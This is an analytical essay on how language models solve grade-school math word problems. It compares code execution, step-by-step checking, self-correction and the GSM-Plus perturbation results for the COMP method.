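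The effective sample is smaller than 1,000, because the same originals recur with different alterations. In one of them, a man has twice as much corn as cannoli. He has 40 cannoli, buys 60 more, and buys 40 fewer corns "than the number of cannolis". Both code methods failed 9 of its 11 altered versions, and chain-of-thought failed 2. This problem accounts for about seven of the 13 extra problems that PAL broke. Its wording is also ambiguous. He ends up with 200 items if "the number of cannolis" means those he bought that day, and 240 if it means all the cannoli he now has.

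All three methods always failed another problem, about the cost of filling a 111-foot flower bed. Pat's flowers are a foot wide, with 1.5 feet between them. She owns 17 and the rest cost $6 each. The model answered about $162, which is correct if each flower takes up 2.5 feet and the bed holds 44. The expected answer of $342 comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the flowers. Kutakh treats this as a misunderstanding by the model but allows that the problem may be ambiguous. It seems more likely that the answer key is wrong.

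Kutakh lists other limits. The study covers one model, and it changes names and numbers together, so their effects can't be separated. It includes no problems with added irrelevant statements. GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training cutoff, and any memorised solutions would probably help chain-of-thought more than code.

### The pen pal who wrote for six hours

One of the original problems shows how a step-by-step loop can carry a mistake forward. Mike has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. The others each send him two five-page letters a week, and he "responds in kind". He writes a page in six minutes, and the question is how many hours a week he spends writing. Two letters to each of three pen pals make six letters, or 30 pages, which take 180 minutes, or 3 hours.

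With step-by-step code the model answered 6 every time. With chain-of-thought and with a single program it was always right. Kutakh suggests that the model counted both the letters Mike receives and those he sends. The run would then have gone something like this:

| Subgoal | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining pen pals | `5 - 2` | 3 |
| Letters per week | `3 * 2 * 2` | 12 |
| Pages per week | `12 * 5` | 60 |
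| Hours per week | `60 * 6 / 60` | 6.0 |

Every line runs, so the interpreter reports no error. Every result after the second is correct given the one before, and the model treats the 12 as correct. More steps don't help, because the model never goes back to the sentence it misread.

Kutakh counts this as eight failures, but all eight used the same original text at temperature 0, so they are closer to one failure repeated eight times. They account for 0.8 of the 1.5 points by which step-by-step code trails chain-of-thought on the originals. The model also failed three of the eight altered versions, so the mistake wasn't entirely due to chance. Code can't be the cause, since the single program got the problem right every time. The step-by-step format may have prompted the misreading, but one problem isn't enough to establish that.

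### When to hand over the arithmetic

Code helps when the numbers are large or awkward, or when the same operation has to run many times. Chen and colleagues point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right. Their largest gains came on questions about financial reports, where figures often run into the millions. On one such set, FinQA, programs raised accuracy from 40.4% to 64.5% for code-davinci-002 and from 58.2% to 74.0% for GPT-4.

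Small models also benefit, because they still make mistakes on easy sums. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (Gangwar, Bhat and Kani, 2025) gives an example of a model that set up a word problem correctly and then wrote 6 + 38 = 42. Training on 1.3 million generated arithmetic examples reduced such errors, and is an option where a calculator isn't available. An interpreter can help only if the model writes code competently. An early GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of GSM8K with chain-of-thought and 8.6% when it wrote programs using Gao and colleagues' method.

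For a capable model and a school problem with small numbers, code adds little and can make it harder to recover from a misreading. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers that their programs gave to questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program used the wrong value, in 33% it had the wrong logic, and in 15% it had both faults. An interpreter can't correct any of these errors. Kutakh notes that Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off on GSM-Plus. When the numbers changed, models that write programs lost a smaller share of their accuracy than models reasoning in words (11.8% against 14.0%), but they lost a larger share when an irrelevant statement was added (40.6% to 43.9%, against 31.8% to 39.4%).

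A reasonable compromise is to choose subgoals in words and send a calculation to the interpreter only if its numbers are long or have awkward decimals. The program should run the model's code in isolation, since that code could, for example, delete files.

Comparing two solutions can also expose a misread problem when the code runs without an error. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes training the same 8-billion-parameter model to write either Python or Lean, a language used mainly for checking proofs. On 500 word problems, every Python program ran, but 25 gave the wrong answer. The Lean version was right on 14 of those 25 and wrong on 16 that Python got right. Rereading the 30 problems where the two disagreed would therefore have covered more than half of the Python errors.

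## Checking a step and deciding when to stop

COMP has no interpreter, so the model has to catch every mistake itself. It uses a correctness check to decide whether a step is right and a completion check to decide whether the result is the quantity the question asked for. It can get one check right and the other wrong.

### Two checks on Janet's eggs

The table gives a perfect checker's reply after each of five possible steps in Janet's problem, where the right answer is $18 a day.

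| Newest step | Is the step correct? | Is the question answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs left to sell: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 | Yes | No |
| Eggs left to sell: 16 − 3 = 13 | No | No |
| Dollars a day: 9 × 2 = 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Dollars a day: 9 × 2 = 16 | No | Yes |
| Dollars a day: 13 × 2 = 26 | The multiplication is, but the 13 is not | Yes |

In the last two rows the chain is wrong, but even a perfect completion check would end the loop, and the program would return $16 or $26.

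A correctness check can catch arithmetic slips, wrong operations and numbers taken from the wrong place. It can't catch a solution that stops too early, because every line may be true, as in the answer about Kelian's recipes. A completion check can catch that, as well as an answer for the wrong person, unit or period.

### Stopping early and stopping late

A loop tends to stop early when an intermediate quantity resembles the target. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) reprints a GSM8K problem that asks how many hours Larry jogs in total if he jogs for 30 minutes a day, on three days in one week and five in the next. After two steps a model would have 8 × 30 = 240, under a subgoal such as "total time Larry jogs". This matches the question except for the unit, and a model that overlooked the unit would answer 240 instead of 4.

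COMP stopped one step late on the original question about Anne's sweets. Its third subgoal matched the question almost word for word, but the fourth step repeated that subgoal and its answer, 78, so the run took 13 calls instead of 10.

A mistaken "No" can also lead to a wrong answer. The model could invent another operation, such as subtracting a second time the packs that Anne kept, and the program would return the new number. COMP has no rule for going back to an earlier result.

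Stopping too early is a worse mistake than continuing too long, because a model that wrongly continues can still stop at the next step, while wrongly stopping ends the run. For example, if a model had a 5% chance of wrongly stopping after each step that left the problem unfinished, about 19% of its runs on five-step problems would end early, since there are four such steps. A completion check should therefore lean towards continuing, provided that the program caps the number of steps and stops when a subgoal repeats.

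### Reviewing a whole answer

Most research on self-checking concerns correctness. In the simplest design, a model reviews its own finished answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, prompted models to answer a question, then to review the answer and describe any problems, then to answer again in the light of the review. They allowed two rounds and gave the models no outside information about which answers were right. These are the results on GSM8K:

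| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,319 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 200 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 200 | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 200 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some of these losses are small. After reviewing, GPT-4-Turbo got three fewer questions right out of 200, and the loss for GPT-3.5-Turbo is about what chance could produce at the temperature of 1 that the researchers used. The results for those two models suggest only that reviewing didn't help. Llama 2 clearly got worse, and GPT-4 got 13 fewer questions right out of 200.

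When a model reviews its answer, it can correct a mistake or introduce one. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5-Turbo subtracted the absent quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave nine bags and $18. On review, it corrected this to 12 bags and $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5. The model correctly answered $75, but on review it wrongly identified a mistake in the calculation. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a right one into a wrong one than the reverse.

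Earlier studies had found that self-correction raised GSM8K scores by about seven points. Huang and colleagues traced this gain to the stopping rule. The earlier researchers had used the answer key to end the correction loop as soon as the answer was right, so the model could fix wrong answers without any risk of changing right ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 84.3% when the key decided when to stop, nearly ten points higher than the 74.7% it reached without the key.

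The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. With a prompt to report any serious problems, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy after one round was 88.0%. With a prompt to verify the answer and explain, it was 91.0%, almost the same as without a review. COMP's instruction to rewrite a step only on a strong belief that it is wrong seems closer to the second, safer prompt.

Ling and colleagues found the opposite bias with a different prompt. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 100 complete GSM8K solutions, half of them flawed, and asked it whether the reasoning was correct. With two worked examples in the prompt, it approved 98% of the sound solutions and caught 2% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as approving every solution. A model may therefore report problems in good work when told to find them, or approve flawed work when asked whether it is correct.

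### One step and the facts it needs

GPT-3.5-Turbo judged steps in GSM8K solutions far better when it saw only the premises each step needed, but this result also depended on showing it a worked example of a review. Without the example, it caught only 26% of the wrong steps, and its overall accuracy fell from 84% to 55%.

COMP's review sends every premise and includes no worked example of a review. Ling and colleagues did not test these two choices together on single steps, but each one took away most of the gain over guessing. Their own method caught only 40% of the wrong steps on AddSub, a set of simpler addition and subtraction problems.

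Their method works only if the model cites its premises as it writes. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, removed that requirement. They took ordinary chains of thought and added the links afterwards, in three stages:

1. For each step, a model picks out the earlier steps that it depends on. The ideal set is just large enough to verify the step, so that removing any member would leave the step unsupported.
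2. The model checks the step's arithmetic in isolation, and then its logic against the chosen premises alone.
3. A program follows the links and marks any step that is sound in itself but depends on a faulty one. The researchers call this an accumulation error.

The last row of Janet's table shows an accumulation error. The multiplication 13 × 2 = 26 is correct, but the 13 is wrong.

This procedure identified errors 6 to 16 points more accurately than a single prompt containing the whole chain, on solutions to GSM8K and three other sets of mathematics problems. It depends on finding the premises, because a missing one can make a valid step look unsupported. On GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises and Llama 3.1 70B found 98%, but Qwen 2.5 7B found only 64%. The procedure also needs about three model calls per step, compared with one for COMP's review.

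However, a reviewer who sees only the cited premises can miss a relevant fact that the step left out. Suppose the model computes the eggs left to sell as 16 − 3 = 13 and cites the eggs laid and the eggs eaten. The reviewer then sees two true facts and a correct subtraction, but no mention of the muffins. Omissions like this are probably common, as they were in the LaMDA chains. A second prompt could give the reviewer the full list to check for unused facts that bear on the subgoal, but this would require another call and bring the distractors back.

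### Better checks, the same answers

Ling and colleagues found that judging steps more accurately did not lead to more correct answers. For each problem, they sampled ten solutions, had the model vote three times on whether each step was correct, discarded any solution with a failed step, and took the most common answer among the rest. This was slightly less accurate than taking the most common answer among ten solutions in the same format without checking the steps.

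The filter had little effect partly because the right answer and the leading wrong one were more than two votes apart in 91.6% of GSM8K problems, so discarding a few solutions rarely altered the result. In the other 8.4%, the filter removed 46.2% of the solutions with the right answer and 40.6% of those with a wrong one, so the share of solutions with the right answer fell from 49.4% to about 47%.

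About three-quarters of the discarded right answers contained a real fault in their reasoning, though sometimes a trivial one. One solution correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches but cited only one of the two premises it had used. In a worse case, the question was how much more likely Jerry is to roll a number above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The correct working is 50% − 25% = 25%, but the model wrongly took the probabilities to be 1/3 and 1/12, which also happen to differ by 1/4.

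Discarding Jerry's solution wastes a good vote if the user wants only the number, but it is the right decision if the user, such as a pupil, will read the explanation. Ling and colleagues mainly wanted sound reasoning, and the filter worked by that standard.

The method also failed to catch some misreadings. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies and receives 27 pennies from her father and 19 from her mother. The question is how many pennies she now has. The answer is 63, but GPT-3.5-Turbo first converted the quarters into 250 pennies. Each later step followed from that one, and the check did not detect the error.

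### What counts as a wrong step

Researchers have since built benchmarks to measure how well models find mistakes. Two of them, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, contain solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step. *Hard2Verify* (2025) has 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that recent models wrote to difficult open-ended problems. The annotators judged 58% of the steps correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. Errors tended to appear in the middle of a solution, after a few steps.

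The benchmarks differ from Mukherjee and colleagues on how to label a step that follows correctly from a mistake. The judging prompt for Hard2Verify, which *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reprints, counts it as incorrect. The difference matters in a loop because each label calls for a different repair. If the model labels Janet's 13 × 2 = 26 simply as wrong, COMP has it rewrite that step, although the mistake is in the step before. The model might go back to the problem and start again from nine eggs, but the procedure doesn't require it to. With links between steps, a program could return to the first faulty step, fix it and redo only the steps that depend on it.

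One average score can also hide how a checker fails. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a model's overall tendency to accept or reject steps "strictness", and scores the model separately on fully correct solutions and on flawed ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an extreme case of leniency, scoring 98% on correct whole solutions and 2% on flawed ones. A designer needs both scores because a lenient checker wastes calls and a strict one rewrites good steps.

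### Errors planted in the working

COMP includes the model's earlier steps in every call, so a mistake missed in one review appears in the next prompt as part of an accepted solution. Two groups of researchers tested how models respond to such mistakes without a separate checking prompt.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then planted an error, for example by moving a decimal point, switching an operation or altering a phrase. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. In a second version, all models continued the same partial solutions, which a separate model had written. These are some of the GSM8K results:

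| Model | No planted error | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

The smaller models nearly always carried the error through to the answer. The larger conventional models recovered in fewer than half of the problems, while R1, a reasoning model, lost less than ten points. In one recovery, the problem set Eliza's overtime pay at 1.2 times her usual rate, but the planted text gave 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then corrected this to the problem's 1.2 and restarted that step. The researchers note that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural ones, so these recovery rates could be too high.

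Aravindan and Kejriwal ran a similar test on 13 newer models, planting each kind of fault in GSM8K's own worked solutions to 100 problems. A wrong sum lowered accuracy by 18 points on average, but the drop depended heavily on model size. Ministral 3B lost 58 points and Gemma 3 4B lost 56, while GPT 5.2 lost 7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. With 100 problems per test, differences of a few points between the strong models mean little.

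One altered solution added Mark's 42 and 14 buttons to get 54. GPT-4o mini took half of 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Another gave Carmen 40 − 7 = 89 dollars. Gemini 3 Flash identified the 89 as a typo and continued with the correct value, 33.

Changes of unit were harder to notice. In these tests the planted line was arithmetically true but in the wrong unit, as when the 160 minutes that David needs to wash his windows became 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o mini answered 9,600, although the question asked for minutes. It lost 20 points on these problems, while the average loss was about 9. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that some questions don't specify a unit, so a few of these "errors" may be defensible. A correctness check would not flag David's line, because the conversion is right. A model would catch the mistake only in the completion check, by comparing units as well as quantities.

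The researchers also added false comments to correct solutions, claiming that the problem's author thinks some sum has a different result. Most models ignored them, and the average loss was 3 points, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 17. On a problem about someone who does five more squats each day, Ministral 8B answered 60 instead of 45 because it reread the problem so that the daily increase kept growing, though it didn't adopt the false sum. A mistaken review in COMP could mislead a weak model in the same way.

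### Another reviewer

These results are only indirect evidence about whether the same model should do the checking, because the experiment had models continue solutions rather than judge them. Llama 3.3 70B and R1 continued their own text and another model's about equally well, so a change of author alone doesn't seem to make errors easier to notice. QwQ did far worse with another model's text. Silver and colleagues suggest that it starts to check itself only when the preceding text is in its usual style.

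More capable models seem to be better at checking steps. In Ling and colleagues' step check, Vicuna-7B caught 14% of the wrong GSM8K steps, Vicuna-13B caught 32% and GPT-3.5-Turbo caught 84%. Training on 2,000 examples of judged steps raised both Vicuna models to 72%, but it also made them stricter with correct steps, of which they accepted 68% and 74%, down from 80% and 86%.

Several copies of one model don't make up for a weak reviewer. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise one another's GSM8K answers over two rounds. This took nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

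### Valid steps that look unusual

A reviewer also has to accept correct steps that it wouldn't have written itself. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested this with linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. They kept each equation fixed and varied the worked solution. The usual solution collects the x terms and then the numbers. An unusual one might double both sides first:

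8x + 14 = 4x − 10
4x = −24
x = −6

An unusual solution can reach the same answer as the usual one through valid steps. GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning each judged 1,080 usual and 1,080 unusual solutions. They had to say whether the final answer was right, whether every step was valid, and where the first error was. An exact checking program supplied the correct labels.

| Result | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-Reasoning |
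|---|---|---|---|
| Valid usual solutions rejected | 1.7% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| Valid unusual solutions rejected | 75.6% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| First error located, usual solutions | 98.1% | 86.0% | 95.9% |
| First error located, unusual solutions | 24.1% | 14.4% | 19.8% |

A cautious reader might object to two of the six kinds of unusual step, squaring both sides and multiplying by an expression that contains x, because they can introduce false solutions. Working that uses them is valid only because it tests each candidate at the end. But solutions that use these steps make up only a third of the unusual ones, so they can't account for rejection rates above 75%.

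Unfamiliar working even affected how well GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer. When a solution contained an invalid step but ended with the correct value, the model marked that value correct in 97% of cases if the working was of the usual kind, and in 68% if it was unusual. It could have checked the value without the working by substituting it into the equation. In the example, x = −6 makes both sides equal −17.

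When GPT-OSS 20B judged whether every step of an unusual solution was valid, taking a majority vote over seven judgments lowered its accuracy from 54% to 31%. Most of the judgments shared the same bias, which voting can't remove. Training with explanations from a stronger model helped some models and harmed others. The same recipe raised Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on this task from 63% to 97% but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 53% to 42%.

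Linear equations are a narrow test, and word problems may leave less room for odd but valid steps. They still leave some, since COMP's algebraic solution to the reversed problem about Adam's apples depended on the review accepting the x.

### Recomputing instead of judging

A model can check a step by working out the result again and comparing the two, instead of judging the step. An interpreter can redo the arithmetic, so a second attempt by the model is useful mainly for catching wrong plans.

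Piehl, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Math Word Problems Using Estimation Verification and Equation Generation*, checked only the final answer, using estimation, a method that school teachers recommend. GPT-3.5-Turbo turned the problem into equations, and a solver computed the answer. In a separate prompt, the model made a rough estimate from the problem. The system accepted the answer if it and the estimate were within a set margin of each other, 40% to 50% depending on the benchmark. Otherwise the model tried again with the estimate as a hint, and the system accepted an answer once it had come up twice in three attempts.

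Adding the estimate raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points on three sets of problems. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra attempts rather than the comparison. The full method scored 82.2% on GSM8K, ahead of chain-of-thought prompting with handwritten examples (76.4%) but behind the best competing method (84.3%).

Such a wide margin catches only large errors. It would accept Janet's $26 even if the estimate were exactly right at $18, and with an estimate of 62 sweets it would accept the 50 that chain-of-thought prompting produced for Anne's friends. It would reject the $36,500 that a model gave for Jill's pay, because the correct figure of $57,500 is more than 50% higher.

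COMP could check each step by calculating it again. The program would send the problem and subgoal in a fresh call, without the draft, and compare the new value with the draft's. If they matched exactly, the step would stand. If not, a third attempt would decide. The model would never have to judge whether its own work was right, which Huang and colleagues found it does unreliably, and a wrong draft couldn't influence the second calculation. When the values agreed, the check would take one call per step, the same as COMP's present review, but none of these studies tested this design.

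Recomputing a step would also share a weakness with voting, because a second attempt can repeat the first one's error. A second step-by-step run by Claude Haiku 4.5 on the problem about Mike's pen pals would have agreed with the first on six hours. Recomputing works best when the second attempt changes the method as well as the wording, for example by using an estimate instead of a set of equations.

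## Testing whether the gain survives changes to the problem

In its first test, COMP solved 92 of 120 GSM8K questions and chain-of-thought prompting solved 89. If the three extra answers came from more careful reading, planning and checking, COMP should also help on altered versions of the questions. GSM-Plus has eight altered versions of every GSM8K test question, and the same test included all 960 altered versions of those 120 questions.

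### One problem, eight changes

Li and colleagues chose the changes with the mathematician George Polya's account of problem solving in mind. In that account, people identify the relevant facts, find the structure of the problem, calculate, and then verify. These are the eight versions of Janet's problem, with the answers that follow from them:

| Kind of change | What is different | Answer |
|---|---|---|
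| Number substitution | 20 eggs, five eaten, six baked, $3 an egg | $27 |
| Digit expansion | 1,600 eggs, 400 of them baked | $2,394 |
| Decimals and fractions | She eats 1/4 and charges $2.50 an egg | $20 |
| Added operation | She also uses two eggs for a hair mask | $14 |
| Reversed operation | She makes $18 a day, and the question is the price of an egg | $2 |
| Rewording | The same facts in other words | $18 |
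| Distractor | Two eggs go to a parrot, and a neighbour replaces them | $18 |
| Missing information | The number of eggs laid is gone | None |

The $20 figure depends on reading 1/4 as a quarter of the day's eggs. It could also mean a quarter of one egg, though the writer is very unlikely to have intended that.

Some changes make the problem harder, so a lower score on the altered versions isn't always a sign of fragility. The hair mask adds a subtraction, so a model with a fixed chance of error per step would do worse on it. Changes to decimals and fractions can also alter the plan. In one seed question, Betsy's part of a meal took 18 minutes longer than Donovan's, and the whole meal took 98 minutes. In the perturbed version, her part took "1.8 times longer" and the meal took 9.8 hours, which turns an addition into a multiplication. The expected answer of 6.3 hours for her part is correct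 if the phrase means "1.8 times as long", but a strict reader could take it as 2.8 times as long and get about 7.2 hours.

Other changes of this kind affect only the notation and still cause errors. In one problem, Paul has 80 marbles and loses a quarter of them. When the quarter was written as 0.25 of his total marbles, SEGO-13B, a model trained to write programs, subtracted 0.25 of a marble.

### From GPT-4's drafts to a benchmark

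GPT-4 drafted every altered question and answer in GSM-Plus. Five annotators, who had each qualified by judging 24 altered versions of three questions, then checked the drafts and corrected the faulty ones with as few edits as possible. They revised 18.85% of the drafts overall, but the share varied greatly with the type of change. They accepted 97.5% of the reworded questions, 75.8% of those with an added operation, and only 29.8% of the reversed ones.

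At least three annotators judged each of 1,000 drafts and agreed about 90% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.567. It can be this much lower because most drafts were fine, so annotators who accepted nearly everything would usually agree. Still, 0.567 is modest, and some faulty questions probably got through.

GPT-4 might have had an advantage on questions it wrote. It scored 87.36% on its own drafts and 85.58% on the corrected set, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that any advantage is small. In July 2024 they released a second version of the benchmark, which removed unrealistic numbers, such as ages over 100, and some ambiguous wording. They reran their main experiments and found similar scores.

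### Two ways to score the drop

The performance drop rate (PDR) is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when the questions change:

PDR = 1 − (accuracy on perturbed problems ÷ accuracy on seed questions)

On the full benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 73.62% on the seed questions and 61.19% on the perturbed versions, a drop rate of 1 − 61.19/73.62, or 16.9%. GPT-4's drop rate is 8.2%. Three people who answered 50 seed questions and their perturbed versions did slightly better on the perturbed ones, so their drop rate is about −2%.

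The drop rate is relative, so the same loss in points gives a weaker model a higher rate. A model that falls from 90% to 80% has a drop rate of 11%, and one that falls from 40% to 30% has a rate of 25%. A prompting method can therefore lower the rate by raising the seed score, even if the gap in points stays the same.

Missing information, one of the eight kinds of change, has a large effect on the drop rate for some models. LLaMA-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, noticed that information was missing in 0.3% of such problems. Excluding these problems lowers its drop rate from 29.4% to 19.4%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 16.9% to 14.2%. According to the score lists on Li and colleagues' project page, several models trained to write programs scored zero on these problems. A program that runs to the end will usually print a number, even when the problem doesn't give enough information to determine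 the answer.

The second score is the share of pairs solved together. Each seed question forms a pair with each of its eight altered versions, and the score is the percentage of these 10,552 pairs in which the model solves both problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 51.36%. Subtracting that figure from its two accuracy scores gives the other possible outcomes:

| | Altered version solved | Altered version failed |
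|---|---|---|
| Seed solved | 51.36% | 22.26% |
| Seed failed | 9.83% | 16.55% |

The model failed 30% of the altered versions of questions it had solved, a good deal more than the 12-point fall in accuracy suggests. It also solved 37% of the altered versions of questions it had failed. Li and colleagues give an example of this second kind of change from a different model, MetaMath-Mistral. In the question, Duncan is 60, and eight years ago he was twice as old as Adam was four years ago. The task is to find how old Adam will be in eight years. The model answered 34 to the original wording and 38, which is correct, after GPT-4 had rephrased it.

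### COMP on 960 altered problems

For the test of COMP, Li and colleagues drew 120 seed questions at random and used all eight altered versions of each. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every problem once with each method. The paper gives percentages, and multiplying them by the number of problems gives these counts:

| Problems | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most | COMP | COMP against chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
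| Seed questions (120) | 89 | 89 | 92 | +3 |
| Number substitution (120) | 84 | 82 | 90 | +6 |
| Digit expansion (120) | 91 | 90 | 90 | −1 |
| Decimals and fractions (120) | 80 | 86 | 75 | −5 |
| Added operation (120) | 61 | 55 | 63 | +2 |
| Reversed operation (120) | 76 | 76 | 77 | +1 |
| Rewording (120) | 87 | 87 | 94 | +7 |
| Distractor (120) | 76 | 78 | 75 | −1 |
| Missing information (120) | 49 | 47 | 65 | +16 |
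| All altered problems (960) | 604 | 601 | 629 | +25 |

The paper gives least-to-most prompting 65.52% on distractors, which isn't a whole number of problems out of 120. The method's overall score implies 65.00%, or 78 problems, so the printed figure looks like a misprint and needed correcting.

Chain-of-thought and least-to-most both scored 74.17% on the GSM8K seed problems, and COMP scored 76.67%. On the altered problems in GSM-Plus, chain-of-thought scored 62.92%, least-to-most 62.60% and COMP 65.52%. Li and colleagues report that COMP improved on least-to-most by 3.4% on GSM8K and 4.7% on GSM-Plus. These are relative gains, equivalent to 2.5 and 2.9 percentage points.

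The gap between seeds and altered problems barely changed, from 11.25 points with chain-of-thought to 11.15 with COMP. The drop rate fell from 15.2% to 14.5%, mostly because COMP scored higher on the seeds. With that higher seed score, an unchanged gap of 11.25 points would have given a drop rate of 14.7%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COMP doesn't close the gap.

Of the 25 extra correct answers, 16 came from problems with missing information. On the other 840 altered problems, COMP was ahead by nine answers, or 1.1 points, which is less than its lead on the seeds. Without the missing-information problems, the gap between seed and altered accuracy is 8.1 points with chain-of-thought and 9.5 with COMP, and the drop rate rises from 10.9% to 12.4%. By that measure COMP made the model slightly less robust, although differences of this size mean little with 120 seeds.

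On problems with changed numbers, COMP gained six with substituted numbers, lost one with longer numbers and lost five with decimals and fractions, so both methods solved 255 of 360. One would expect this from a loop without a calculator. Li and colleagues give much the same explanation, that COMP mainly improves subgoals and leaves calculation errors in place.

Some or all of these gains could be luck. On the seeds, COMP at best solved three questions that chain-of-thought failed and failed none that chain-of-thought solved. A fair coin lands on the same side in all three flips one time in four, and any other split with the same net gain would be weaker evidence. The gains of six and seven, on substituted numbers and rewording, would pass the usual 5% threshold only if COMP failed at most one problem that chain-of-thought solved. Even then, with eight kinds of change to compare, one such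 result by chance would not be surprising.

The sample of questions also matters. With chain-of-thought, the model solved 63.3% of the 120 reversed problems in the sample, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on all 1,319 reversed problems is 55.2%. On problems with missing information, the score was 40.8% on the sample and 47.3% on the full set. The prompts may have differed between these tests, but a random draw of 120 questions can easily produce differences of this size. Comparing methods on the same 120 questions removes much of the noise but doesn't guarantee that the gains would carry over to the rest.

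### The instruction to answer "None"

Li and colleagues attribute COMP's gains to its repeated cycle of generating and verifying steps. The largest gain has a simpler explanation. COMP's prompts include a line about answering "None" when a problem has no valid answer. For problems with missing information, the scorer marks a solution as correct if it contains any of 21 phrases, including "does not specify", "cannot determine" and the word "none".

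If the other methods' prompts didn't contain the same instruction, only COMP's prompts explained how to answer one-eighth of the altered problems. The paper prints all of COMP's prompts but not the chain-of-thought or least-to-most prompts used for comparison. The repository's front page lists the prompt types but not their text.

The closest evidence is the prompt GPT-4 was given to draft the benchmark's answers. It requires a final value after four hash signs and has no instruction for problems without one. The chain-of-thought solutions printed in the paper end in the same format, so the baseline probably used this prompt or a similar one. Confirming that the baseline prompts lacked the line about "None" would require seeing them.

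The rest of the results fit this explanation. COMP gained 16 problems on the one kind of change where the line helps, and 9 on the other seven kinds combined. Least-to-most also breaks a problem into parts, but it did slightly worse than chain-of-thought on missing information (47 against 49), so decomposition alone doesn't seem to be enough for the model to detect missing information.

COMP's structure could still have contributed. A numbered list of premises might make it obvious that the number of eggs the ducks lay is missing, and the completion check gives the model another chance to notice that no subgoal will reach the target. I suspect the instruction had most of the effect, but the published results can't separate its effect from the structure's. Someone could test this by adding the same line to the chain-of-thought prompt, without extra calls, and seeing how many of the 16 problems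 remain. *When Not to Answer* (2024) tests this kind of wording in prompts that get GPT models to abstain on unanswerable word problems.

Such a control also has to measure losses on problems that do have an answer, since a model allowed to answer "None" may do so there and be marked wrong. A prompt that makes the model overcautious could therefore score higher on problems with missing information and lower on the others.

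The scorer is also rather lenient. If a model wrote that Janet's problem does not specify the number of eggs, then assumed 16 and answered $18, the published rule would count the solution as correct because it contains an accepted phrase. The scores for missing information therefore overstate how often the model declined to answer, whichever method is used.

A stricter approach uses a solver to determine whether a problem can be answered, rather than relying on the model's judgment. In *Robustness Assessment of Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), the model translates the problem into SMT-LIB, a formal language for stating constraints, and a solver checks whether any set of values satisfies the constraints and whether the answer is unique. In Janet's problem without the number of eggs, the solver could set that number to 16 and get $18, or to 20 and get $26, so it would reject the problem because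 the answer isn't unique. It would also reject a problem whose facts contradict each other, since no values would fit. The method still fails if the model fills in the missing number while translating.

### Irrelevant clauses in 2026

GPT-3.5-Turbo is a weak model by current standards, so its 11-point gap may be a poor guide to what a user would see now. The best-known later test is GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple made from 100 GSM8K questions. They changed names and numbers, and also added clauses that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's went from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

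*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of them usable. The first results reproduced the original drop in accuracy. GPT-5.5 then labelled every clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and kept 117 problems. On those, accuracy fell by zero to two points, statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

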